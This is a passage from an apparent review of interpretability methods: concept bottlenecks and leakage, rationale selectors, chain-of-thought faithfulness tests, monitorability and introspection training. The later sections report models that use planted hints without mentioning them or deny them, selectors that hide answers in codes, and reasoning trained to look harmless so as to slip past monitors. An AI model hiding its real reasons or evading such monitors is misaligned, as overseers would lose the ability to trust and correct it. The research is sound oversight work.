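They tested these methods on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists had graded, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The arthritis grade runs from 0 to 3, and the table gives the square root of the average squared error in predicting it. For the ordinary network, the last column shows how often probes misread the attributes from its representations.

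| Training | Error in arthritis grade | Wrong species (%) | Wrong bird attributes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5 | 9.3 |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the X-rays, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. The X-rays were a favourable case, because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, joint training came within 2.4 percentage points of the ordinary network, but the other two methods were more than six points behind.

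Concepts can also make a model less likely to be misled by backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified the species 62.7% of the time, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Several species share each attribute, so the attribute appears against several backgrounds during training and is less closely tied to any one of them.

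### Correcting a concept at test time

If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur, she can correct the bone-spur value and let f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by copying in the true labels from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes, partly because the groups were corrected in random order.

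Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their bird results are optimistic. They gave all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote and assumed that experts never misidentify an attribute. Each correction therefore also gives the model information about the species that may not be visible in the photograph.

Corrections helped the independently trained models most, because their second part had learned from true concept labels. Without corrections, these models did slightly worse than the others on the X-rays. In a joint model with a very small λ, replacing the predicted X-ray concepts with their true values slightly increased the error. The second part had evidently learned to rely on information in the predicted values other than the concepts they were named after.

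In the sequential and joint bird models, concept values are scores with no fixed number for "yes". To correct a concept, Koh and colleagues therefore set it to the 95th percentile of its training values for "yes" or the 5th for "no". This keeps each value within the range seen in training, as the validity condition requires, though the combination of values may still be new to the network.

Correcting a concept also gives a counterfactual explanation, such as "without the narrow joint space, the model would not have predicted severe arthritis". This explains the model's prediction rather than the patient's disease because, as Koh and colleagues note, a feature such as swelling may help to predict arthritis without causing it.

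### What an exact sum leaves open

If the last step is a weighted sum, each concept's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight. Some designs also add a residual, which is the part of the score that no concept accounts for. Suppose a bank's network gives an applicant this refusal score:

| Part of the score | Contribution |
|---|---|
| High debt relative to income | 1.2 |
| Missed payments | 0.5 |
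| Long employment | −0.3 |
| Residual | 0.9 |
| Total | 2.3 |

Setting the first contribution to zero lowers the score by 1.2, to 1.1. The agreement condition holds exactly, because the explanation and the network do the same addition.

The sum would be just as exact if the first variable had the wrong name. Earlier layers might compute that variable mostly from the applicant's postal code, and deleting the variable would still lower the score by 1.2. To check the name, someone can change only the debts on the form and see whether the variable changes, then do the same with only the postal code.

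The residual could also contain the postal code, or anything else the network has learned. If the bank refuses applicants with a score above 2.0, removing the residual would reverse the decision, since the named concepts add up to only 1.4. An explanation that lists only the three concepts therefore leaves out something the refusal depended on.

Deleting a contribution also differs from changing the applicant's circumstances. If she paid off her debts, the network would process a different form, and the other contributions and the residual might change too.

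### How concepts leak

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) exposed concept leakage, in which a concept variable carries information beyond the concept it is named for. The researchers trained X-ray models with only one of the ten concepts and compared each with a model given the true value of that concept. A model that estimates the concept from an image should not outperform one given the true value unless its estimate carries extra information.

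For every concept, the jointly trained model beat the model given the true value. With the tenth concept alone, the joint model's error was 0.44, compared with 0.80 for the model given the true value. The joint model was almost as accurate as one with all ten concepts, which had an error of 0.42, so a single number evidently carried much of the network's information about the knee. The independently trained model had an error of 0.79, so it showed no such advantage.

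Joint training encourages g to encode extra information useful for the task in the concept values. But in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found leakage even when g was trained without the task. They trained a network to recognise two concepts in pictures of handwritten digits, "is a four" and "is a five", using pictures that contained no fours or fives. The correct value of both concepts was therefore always "no". A second network then used the two concept values to predict whether each digit was odd or even. It should have been right 50% of the time but was right 69% of the time.

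This can happen because the concept values are probabilities. A 9 usually looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it might get a value of 0.02 for "is a four" while a 0 gets 0.001. Both values mean "no", but the second network can learn that the slightly higher one suggests an odd digit. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the effect geometrically, treating the concept values as a projection of the input into fewer dimensions that preserves some of its structure.

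Leakage gets worse when an important concept is missing. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but gave it named concepts for only two of them. If those two have the same sign, they settle the answer. If they differ, the answer depends on the third number, and a model given only the two concepts can do no better than chance in those cases. Such a model has an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained network reached 0.999, so its two variables must have carried information about the third number.

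A reader can easily misinterpret a model like this. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease using a variable named "increased tremors". Even if the variable predicts the disease well, increased tremors may not, because the variable may contain other information about the patient. Correcting the variable by hand could also erase that information and change the diagnosis for a reason unrelated to tremors.

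### Remedies for leakage

Independent training is the simplest remedy. The second part is trained without the first part's values, so it can't learn to use any information hidden in them. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that this may be the only one of the three methods that achieves the goals of concept bottlenecks. On the bird photographs, it was about four percentage points less accurate than joint training.

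Another idea is to add unnamed variables so that information missing from the concept list can be stored there instead of in the named concepts. When Mahinpei and colleagues tried this with the three numbers, the extra variable did not reliably capture the missing concept, and it sometimes carried information about the two named ones.

They also tested concept whitening, which aligns each concept with its own direction in the representation and removes the correlations between directions. They could still predict every concept from every direction. Removing correlation doesn't remove all dependence. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 has no correlation with its square, although it determines the square completely.

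Rounding each value to "yes" or "no" removes the small differences that revealed the odd digits. But many rounded concepts can still describe the input in detail, since 20 yes-or-no values have more than a million combinations. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless, randomly chosen yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than one might expect. Later work cited in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) includes GlanceNets, a design described as "leak-proof", and an information-theoretic way of measuring leakage.

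Anyone with concept labels can test for leakage without redesigning the network, by training one model to predict the answer from the true labels and another to predict it from the network's concept values. If the second model is clearly more accurate, the values contain information beyond the named concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating this as a sign that the list of concepts needs revising with an expert's help.

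### Concepts without human labels

Even when a network predicts a concept correctly, it may be using the wrong part of the picture. Margeloiu and colleagues found that saliency maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and that maps for "leg color" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that a network can predict the length of a bill without seeing the bill. This is possible because the labels give all birds of a species the same attributes, so a network that recognises the species from its back can infer the bill's length. The maps may also be unfaithful, and Margeloiu and colleagues warn that existing saliency methods may not suit these models.

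Labelling hundreds of concepts by hand is expensive, so many newer designs use other models to do it. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) use GPT-4o to propose concepts such as "black beak" and CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to judge which concepts appear where. They found that earlier designs of this kind often based concepts on irrelevant parts of the image. Their design learns one prototype per concept and trains the network to base each concept on the regions that match its prototype.

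Jeon and colleagues tested the design by blacking out the part of the picture that contained a concept and measuring how far the concept's score fell. They also compared Grad-CAM maps with boxes drawn around the parts. They report better localisation than earlier designs, with similar accuracy. On three of four datasets, the concepts that contributed most to a decision were also more often present in the picture. However, GPT-4o both proposed the concepts and judged whether they were present.

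A designer can also extract concepts from a network that is already trained. A sparse autoencoder can supply the features, a person or a language model names them, and a new last layer computes the answer from the named features. These concepts reflect distinctions the network already makes, but someone has to check the names because they are added afterwards. Madsen and colleagues point out that a feature can stand out statistically without matching any idea a person would recognise. They also cite research in which repeating the extraction with different random starting values produced different features.

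### How Steerling-8B uses concepts

Guide Labs built a concept module into its language model Steerling-8B. The results described here are the company's own.

To make the concept library, a language model tagged 44 million short passages with about 14 million different tags. Software grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates. A language model then named the remaining clusters. Nearly all of the 33,732 final concepts are topics, and the rest describe things like tone. A separate network labelled the training text with these concepts.

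The labels show that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not which word expresses it. During training, the model therefore combines its values for the tokens into the probability that at least one of them expresses the concept. If three tokens have values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. The concept loss compares this probability with the label.

The concept module sits just before the last layer and splits the representation h into three parts:

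h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The unnamed concepts are variables that the model learns without labels, and it has three times as many of them as named concepts. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active for each token. Because the last layer is linear, each output score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual.

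Madsen and colleagues define the residual as what remains of h after the concepts are subtracted. The three parts therefore always add up to h, and the last layer receives the same numbers as without the split. Unlike the bottleneck of Koh and colleagues, this bottleneck doesn't block any information. It depends on training to move information out of the residual, partly by randomly dropping some of the residual so that the model can't rely on it.

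Steerling-8B learns to fill in masked tokens, in blocks of 64, so masking a word is a valid intervention. But the input scores that Madsen and colleagues display come from integrated gradients, with the mask as the baseline. Only the two ends of the path from the mask to the word are states the model was trained on, not the whole path, as they say. The points between are mixtures that correspond to neither a mask nor a word. Masking the word and running the model again avoids this problem.

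### How much of the output the concepts explain

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage as

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

where each term is the total contribution of that part to an output score. The average was 0.876 after the main stages of training, which leaves about 12% for the residual. But the 0.876 includes the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the output a person could read in words.

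The formula can also give a high coverage when large contributions cancel out. If the named concepts contribute 10, the unnamed ones −9 and the residual 1, the score is 2 and the coverage is 0.95, although removing the residual would halve the score. A model designed without the residual would always have a coverage of 1, but Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because the model performed noticeably worse without it.

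To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues borrowed from independent training. At the start, the last layer received only the true concept labels, not the model's own values. They reduced the share of true labels to half during the first stage of training and to zero during the second. By the end, the last layer was learning from the model's own values, which is the situation in which leakage arises. They also measured how independent the named and unnamed concepts are, but their measure detects only linear dependence. Experiments by Mahinpei and colleagues show that uncorrelated variables can still share information, and that unnamed variables don't reliably prevent leakage. An outside tester could look for leakage directly, for example by trying to predict a writer's gender from the value of "sports" alone.

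### Whether people recognise the concepts

Guide Labs tested whether its concept names make sense to people. Nine people saw lists of words that occur unusually often in passages with a given concept label. For each list, they had to name the concept and rate how recognisable it was. Across 100 concepts, they rated 55% of the lists recognisable, 27% borderline and 17% incoherent or noisy.

For 34 of the concepts, eight people then rated how well different names fitted the words, without knowing where the names came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other participants wrote. Names of related but different concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers picked them.

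The word lists came from the training data, so the study supports the names as descriptions of the labelled text but doesn't test what the variables inside Steerling-8B respond to. To check the variables themselves, Madsen and colleagues took the words that each sampled concept variable promotes most strongly and had a language model rate how well they matched the concept's name. The ratings averaged 3.77 out of 5, so the names fit reasonably well overall but not reliably for every concept.

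A person can also check a concept's name by amplifying the concept and reading the resulting text. Madsen and colleagues did this for 72 concepts by adding each concept's direction to the model's representations (steering). A language model rated the presence of the concept and the quality of the text from 0 to 2. After the first stage of training, steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, while describing the concept in the prompt instead scored 0.91 and 1.59. Many of the less common concepts did not respond to steering at any strength, because the model had never encountered such changes in training. They therefore included steering in the second stage, which raised its scores to 1.25 and 1.06.

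### The cost in performance

To test whether the concept module hurts performance more as models grow, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it, varying the computation by a factor of up to about 1,000. They conclude that the module has a small, fixed effect on how fast the loss falls as computation increases. The loss fell slightly faster with the module, but they attribute this to the smallest models starting at a disadvantage. The module accounts for about 89% of the weights in a model with 10 million weights, but only 4% in Steerling-8B.

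Extrapolating from the small models gave a predicted loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the measured loss was 2.72. The prediction depends on an estimate of the lowest loss that any amount of computation could reach. That estimate was 1.94, with a 90% interval from about 0.14 to 2.47, so the experiments provide little evidence about much larger models.

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that were released between 2023 and 2025 and trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The table shows results on two of the tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and the averages over all the tests. The last column is for versions trained to follow instructions, which were evaluated on a partly different set of tests.

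| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average, base model | Average, instruction version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 | not reported |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 51.7 |

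The base model's average is about 11% below the mean of the other models, close to the company's summary of "within ∼10%". For the instruction versions, which are closer to what people use, the gap is about 26%. The models differ in training data and computation, so we can't tell from the table how much of either gap comes from the concept module. Comparing Steerling-8B with a second version trained on the same data without the module would measure this directly.

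## Asking a model to state its own reasons

A concept model can only give reasons from a list that a person wrote or a program extracted. Other networks generate their own explanations, either by quoting the part of the input that supports the answer or by writing reasons in ordinary language. Both kinds are easy to read, but whether they are faithful depends on how the explanation and the answer are connected.

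### Networks that quote their evidence

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a pair of networks on beer reviews whose writers had also rated each beer's look, smell and other aspects. One network, the selector, reads the whole review and picks out some words. The other, the predictor, receives only those words and predicts the rating. Nobody marks the right words for the selector. Training adjusts both networks together to minimise

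(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × words selected + λ₂ × breaks

where a break is any place at which a selected word sits next to an unselected one. With λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.02, a phrase of four adjacent words in the middle of a review costs 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Four scattered words cost 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, so the selector tends to pick short phrases.

For ratings of a beer's look, 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences that people had marked as describing the look, compared with 80.6% for a network with attention. This agreement with people is evidence of plausibility. The argument for faithfulness is based on the design, because the predictor receives only the selected words and cannot use any others.

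Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, simplified the training by separating the two parts:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and score every word, for example by gradients or attention.
2. Keep only the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring phrase, such as 20% of each text.
3. Train a new classifier on these snippets alone.

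The scores in the first step don't have to be faithful, because the final classifier receives only the snippets. Jain and colleagues therefore call the snippets faithful by construction. A customer who disputes a decision can point to a sentence that the final classifier didn't receive. But as with any hard attention, this doesn't explain why the program chose that snippet.

### When the selection carries the answer

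*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2019) describes a selector that picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then get every answer right by checking the word's position. The word is the predictor's only input, but it doesn't explain the classification, because the selector has already classified the text and uses the word's position to pass on the result.

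Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, produced this effect with images of handwritten digits. They trained a selector to pass a single pixel to a predictor, which identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. One pixel's brightness isn't enough to identify a digit, but the selector can encode the digit in the pixel's position by using a different position for each digit. They also proved that when the input fully determines the answer and there are no more classes than input features, the best solution under this kind of training selects at most one feature. The length penalty, meant to make explanations readable, therefore favours this encoding.

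A selector can also leave out an input that determines which other inputs matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has abnormal troponin, heart imaging best predicts whether she will survive, but if her troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can use the troponin value to choose the relevant image and pass on only that image. The explanation omits troponin, although it mattered for every patient.

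*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* tested whether trained networks leave such traces by using a separate classifier to infer each decision from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time for the design of Lei and colleagues and 54.2% for that of Jain and colleagues, compared with 50% for random guessing. On news articles with four categories, it was right 41.4% and 35.4% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The positions carried some information about the answer, and separate training reduced it but didn't remove it. The experiment doesn't prove that the predictors used this information.

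A model can have this problem and still be highly accurate. *FR* (2022) reports an experiment that deliberately started the selector in a skewed state to encourage a code. As the skew increased, the accuracy of the design by Lei and colleagues went from 87.2% to 87.6%, while its F1 score for agreement with words that people had marked fell from 43.9 to 8.8.

Even a sensible selection of words can hide the real reason for a classification. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* gives the example of a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is too short. A selector trained to imitate human highlights might classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran" and then pass on only "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor also classifies the review as negative, and a reader sees a convincing reason that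 had nothing to do with the selector's decision.

### Making the code useless

Yu and colleagues add a third network, trained to predict the answer from the words left out. Training penalises the selector when this network does well. Under the first-word code, nearly all the evidence remains in the leftover words, so the third network succeeds and the selector has to change. Yu and colleagues prove that a selection that meets all their conditions is the best solution to this training problem, but training may not find it. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) cites later work arguing that some of the proposed remedies are not guaranteed to prevent such codes.

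Jethani and colleagues check a finished selector with Eval-X, the substitute network trained on inputs with random gaps. Eval-X had no chance to learn the selector's code, so its accuracy on the selected parts will be low if they contain little real evidence. The same idea can also fix the problem if the selector learns alongside a predictor trained on inputs with random gaps.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, change what fills the gaps. Suppose temperature determines which drinks affect a café's profit. If the software replaces every unselected value with 0, the two networks can agree to blank out the temperature on all warm days, and the 0 itself then means "warm". Hide&Seek uses random values from the data instead, so a replaced temperature looks like any other temperature:

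value received = m × true value + (1 − m) × random value

Here m is a number between 0 and 1 that the selector assigns to each input. Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated inputs. However, the software draws each value independently, so it can produce impossible combinations, such as a January date with a summer temperature, which a predictor could in principle recognise. A small m also lets some of the true value through, so the predictor is not strictly limited to the selected inputs.

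### Networks that imitate human explanations

A quotation can't explain how the evidence supports the answer, so researchers also trained networks to write explanations. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) distinguish introspection, which explains how a network determines its output, from justification, which explains why the evidence fits the output. They chose justification because it may be more useful to people who don't know how the network works.

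Hendricks and colleagues built a program that receives a photograph of a bird and the species that a classifier predicted. It learns to write sentences like the ones people wrote about the photograph, and it gets a reward when another network can identify the species from the sentence alone. Neither goal depends on which features the classifier used. The researchers suggest that the species name could help the program write "red eye" where the picture alone might suggest a red eyebrow. The sentence would then be correct, but perhaps only because that species usually has red eyes.

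The bank's refusal sentences from the first section have the same weakness. If the network refuses an applicant because of her postal code but the loan officer wrote "high debts", training counts "because of your postal code" as an error. Imitation can therefore favour a plausible explanation over a faithful one.

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, trained neural networks on explanations written by people. Each explanation gives the reason for the label on one of about 570,000 pairs of sentences, where the label records whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One explanation is that a man holding a stick is using his hands, so he isn't empty-handed. The researchers tried two ways of connecting a network's explanation to its answer.

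| Order | Correct labels (%) | Correct explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.0 | none written |
| Label first, then explanation | 84.0 | 34.7 |
| Explanation first, then label | 81.7 | 64.3 |

The figures for explanations come from small samples that the researchers graded by hand. For the network that gives the label first, they counted only cases it labeled correctly. That network writes the explanation after choosing the label, so the explanation can't have affected the choice.

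In the last row, a second network receives only the explanation and predicts the label from it, as the predictor does with selected words. Here too, the wording can reveal the label. A classifier given only the human explanations recovered the label 96.8% of the time, and people often used phrases such as "just because … doesn't mean …" for pairs with no definite relation. Camburu and colleagues filtered out the most obvious templates, but a network could still compute a label first and then generate wording to fit it.

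Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, tested models that write a label and an explanation together. One test adds noise to the model's input and checks whether the labels and explanations get worse at the same noise levels. The other checks whether the same input words matter to both. The models did well on both tests, but doing well is necessary for faithfulness, not sufficient. For example, the bank's network and its sentence writer might both depend heavily on the debt figure, even if the sentence misstates how that figure affected the decision.

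### Two uses of a chain of thought

A language model's answer may depend on its chain of thought, since the model uses that text as input. Suppose a model calculates 47 × 86 by writing 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then adding the results to get 4,042. If a tester changes 282 to 292 and the model answers 4,052, the model used the written number.

The text can also justify an answer the model would have given anyway. A model asked for the capital of France might write three sentences about French history, and a tester could replace them with nonsense without changing the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research in which measurements inside the model indicated that its answer was settled early, while it was still writing out its reasoning.

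The two examples look the same on the page, so testers have to change either the question or the reasoning to tell them apart.

### The hint test

The best-known test plants a reason for the answer and checks whether the text mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the procedure:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
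2. Add a hint that points to a different option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep the questions for which the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the reasoning texts acknowledge the hint.

Suppose 80 of 200 answers switch and 20 of those 80 texts mention the hint. The score is 20/80 = 25%. The other 120 questions don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on them. If the model's answers vary even without the hint, some switches may be accidental. If about 8 of the 80 would have happened without the hint, and none of those 8 texts mention it, the rate for the remaining 72 is 20/72, or about 28%.

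Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they found that suggesting an answer shifted the models' outputs considerably, but the models' reasoning did not mention the suggestion. In 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* also cites cases in which a model denied that the question contained a hint but still used it.

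| Study | Models | Share of texts acknowledging the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 | as low as 25% |
| Zaman and Srivastava | Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B | at most 20% |
| *Lie to Me* (2026) | Open-weight reasoning models | 69.7% or 82.6% |

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* gives the Anthropic figure. For the three small models that Zaman and Srivastava tested, almost none of the texts acknowledged hints hidden in the prompt's formatting.

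The two figures from *Lie to Me*, a study of models whose weights anyone can download, come from the same experiment. A language model acting as judge gave the lower one, and an automatic pipeline based partly on keywords gave the higher one. For hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. The judge that Zaman and Srivastava used agreed with their own labels only 80% of the time. Because the scores depend on the scoring method, and the studies also used different models and hints, the table can't show that newer models are more faithful than older ones.

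*Lie to Me* also found that models acknowledged hints more often in their reasoning text than in the final answer shown to the user. Someone who reads only the answer may therefore miss an influence that the model had written down.

### Unfaithful or only incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava object that a text can omit the hint and still describe the other steps correctly. Under the Guide Labs conditions, such a text would have low coverage but would not fail agreement. They give several kinds of evidence that many of the texts are incomplete rather than unfaithful.

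First, they sampled each question many times to estimate the chance that at least one of k texts mentions the hint. For n texts whose answers switched, c of which mention it, the chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If 5 of 20 texts mention the hint, one text drawn at random has a 25% chance of mentioning it, and four have a 72% chance of including at least one that does. With 16 texts and the professor's hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 90%, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in the formatting. Zaman and Srivastava take the rising rates as a sign that the explanations are incomplete. This is weak evidence, because any model that occasionally mentions the hint will eventually do so if sampled enough times, and a user usually sees only one text.

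Their other, stronger argument is that a hint can change the answer by changing the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint. To test for this, one can remove the hint from the question but keep the reasoning that the model wrote under its influence. If the answer still switches, the hint acted at least partly through the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava found such effects in reasoning that never mentions the hint.

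This result supports reading the text as a record of steps that mattered, but not as a complete account of why the model took them. Someone checking a mathematical proof may need only the steps. But the bank's auditor wants to know what prompted the model's argument. If it was an applicant's postal code, even a convincing text doesn't tell her that when it mentions only the applicant's debts.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

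Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, interfered with the text itself. Their tests work as follows:

- Cut the reasoning off after a certain step and make the model answer immediately.
- Insert a mistake, written by another model, and let the model continue from there.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as dots.
- Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning.

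If removing a model's written reasoning changes its answers to 30 of 100 questions, those 30 answers depended on having some text there. The extra tokens also give the model more computation before it answers, so the tester should also try replacing the reasoning with dots. If the dots restore only 2 of the 30 original answers, the content of the text mattered for the other 28. Rewording the reasoning tests whether the model relied on the text's ordinary meaning or on a code hidden in the choice of words. Lanham and colleagues found little sign that such a code contributed to accuracy.

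An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the reasoning, but it may also have noticed the inserted mistake and corrected it, or had a second way of reaching the answer. In that last case, the written reasoning and the internal computation are like the two warning signs in the capped sum, where either is enough to produce the same result. A changed answer isn't conclusive either. Few training texts have a row of dots in place of reasoning, so the model may be responding to the unfamiliar input, which would violate the validity condition.

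The results often contradict those of the hint test. When the reasoning had not mentioned a hint, Zaman and Srivastava found that replacing it with dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and up to 60% for Llama-3.2-3B. They also retrained the models to forget individual reasoning steps. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. Gemma-3-4B was more sensitive than Llama-3.2-3B to the dots but less sensitive to the forgetting, so the ranking of models depends on the test.

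The way a model writes its reasoning can also affect how much its answer depends on that reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compares ordinary chains of thought with a method that splits a question into subquestions and answers them separately. Mistakes inserted into the reasoning changed the answer more often with separate subquestions than with an ordinary chain of thought. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that answers depend more on the reasoning in languages with less training data, though its estimates are small and differ in sign between tests.

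### Tasks that need written reasoning

Most hints in these experiments are so simple that a model can follow them without writing anything down. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that a model's written reasoning is more informative when the model can't do the task without it. The title of the DeepMind paper is its finding: *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

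For example, a tester could replace "the answer is C" with a hint that gives the option's number as the remainder when 17 × 23 is divided by 4. The product is 391 and the remainder is 3, so the hint points to the third option, C. A model that can't do this calculation internally has to write it out, and anyone reading the text will see that it used the hint.

This is a good reason to trust reasoning text more for long, difficult tasks than for quick judgements such as whether to refuse a loan. But a task that is hard for a person may not require the model to write out its reasoning, so users need to test how much worse the model does without it. They need to repeat the test for each new model, since a more capable one may need less text. Even when a model needs the text to do the task, the text can leave out why the model pursued one goal rather than another.

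Training can also weaken the connection between the text and the answer. Korbak and colleagues warned of this in a 2025 paper that, according to Gizmodo, called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI systems. If developers reward reasoning that looks harmless, a model may learn to write harmless-looking text without changing its behaviour. If they reward only correct answers, nothing in the training requires the text to remain readable. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

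### Training models to report on themselves

Developers could instead reward a model for reports that match what they can measure, but they need to know the correct report first. Plunkett and colleagues solved this problem in 2025 by training models to use weights the researchers had chosen at random. The models made choices, for example between apartments, by weighing properties such as natural light and quiet. The researchers then asked the models how much each property counted and compared the reports with the weights. Further training on such questions made the reports more accurate, including reports about decisions outside that training.

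This differs from imitating human explanations, because a plausible report with the wrong weights counts as an error. But a report can be accurate without coming from the state it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer because it learned that sentence in training. He proposes four criteria for a genuine report on an internal state:

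- It describes the state correctly.
- It would change if the state changed.
- The model did not infer the state by reading its own earlier output.
- The model registered the state internally before putting it into words, so that the report is not just a direct translation of the state into language.

To test the second criterion, researchers add the pattern for a concept to a model's internal representations and ask the model whether it detects anything unusual. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changes internal values in this way while keeping the visible text the same, so a correct report can't have come from the text. The last criterion is the hardest to test because researchers have to interpret the model's representations. Lindsey also cautions that some apparent introspection in today's models is made up.

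Binder and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model did better, which suggests that it had access to information that its behaviour alone did not provide. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed, contrasting this result with a 2025 study in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's judgements matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

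Results are also mixed on whether accuracy carries over to new questions. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, which worked on simple tasks but not on more complex ones. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that models learned to make decisions long before they could report on them faithfully. The faithful reports then appeared quite suddenly, with some transfer between tasks. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to report behaviours they acquired in earlier training. It covers a much more varied set of behaviours than previous work and reports much broader success on unfamiliar ones, but leaves open whether the models have privileged access to facts about themselves.

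Carry-over can also have a simpler cause. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 questions with randomly assigned words. The model then became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", a question that was not in the training. It may only have learned to associate each prompt with a word, and then produced that word when asked about that prompt. To rule this out, researchers need questions whose correct report differs from the answer the model would give anyway.

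A bank could use the method of Plunkett and colleagues to train its model on invented applications with known weights, then ask the model how much the postal code counts in real ones. Because nobody set that weight in advance, the bank would still have to check the model's answer by changing the postal code on real applications and measuring the effect.

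## Tracing the computation inside a trained network

A bank can check what its model reports about itself by changing applications and running the model again. If it has the weights, it can also look for the reason inside the model. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability. It usually takes four steps:

1. Find internal features, which are neurons or directions in a representation that respond to an identifiable property.
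2. Label each feature, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most.
3. Connect the features into a circuit by working out how strongly each one affects the next.
4. Change the features and check whether the output changes as the circuit predicts.

Until someone takes the last step, the circuit is only a hypothesis.

### Probes and concept directions

The simplest way to find a feature is to train a probe. A researcher runs the network on inputs that do or don't have some property, stores the representation h from one layer, and fits

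probability of the property = σ(w · h + b)

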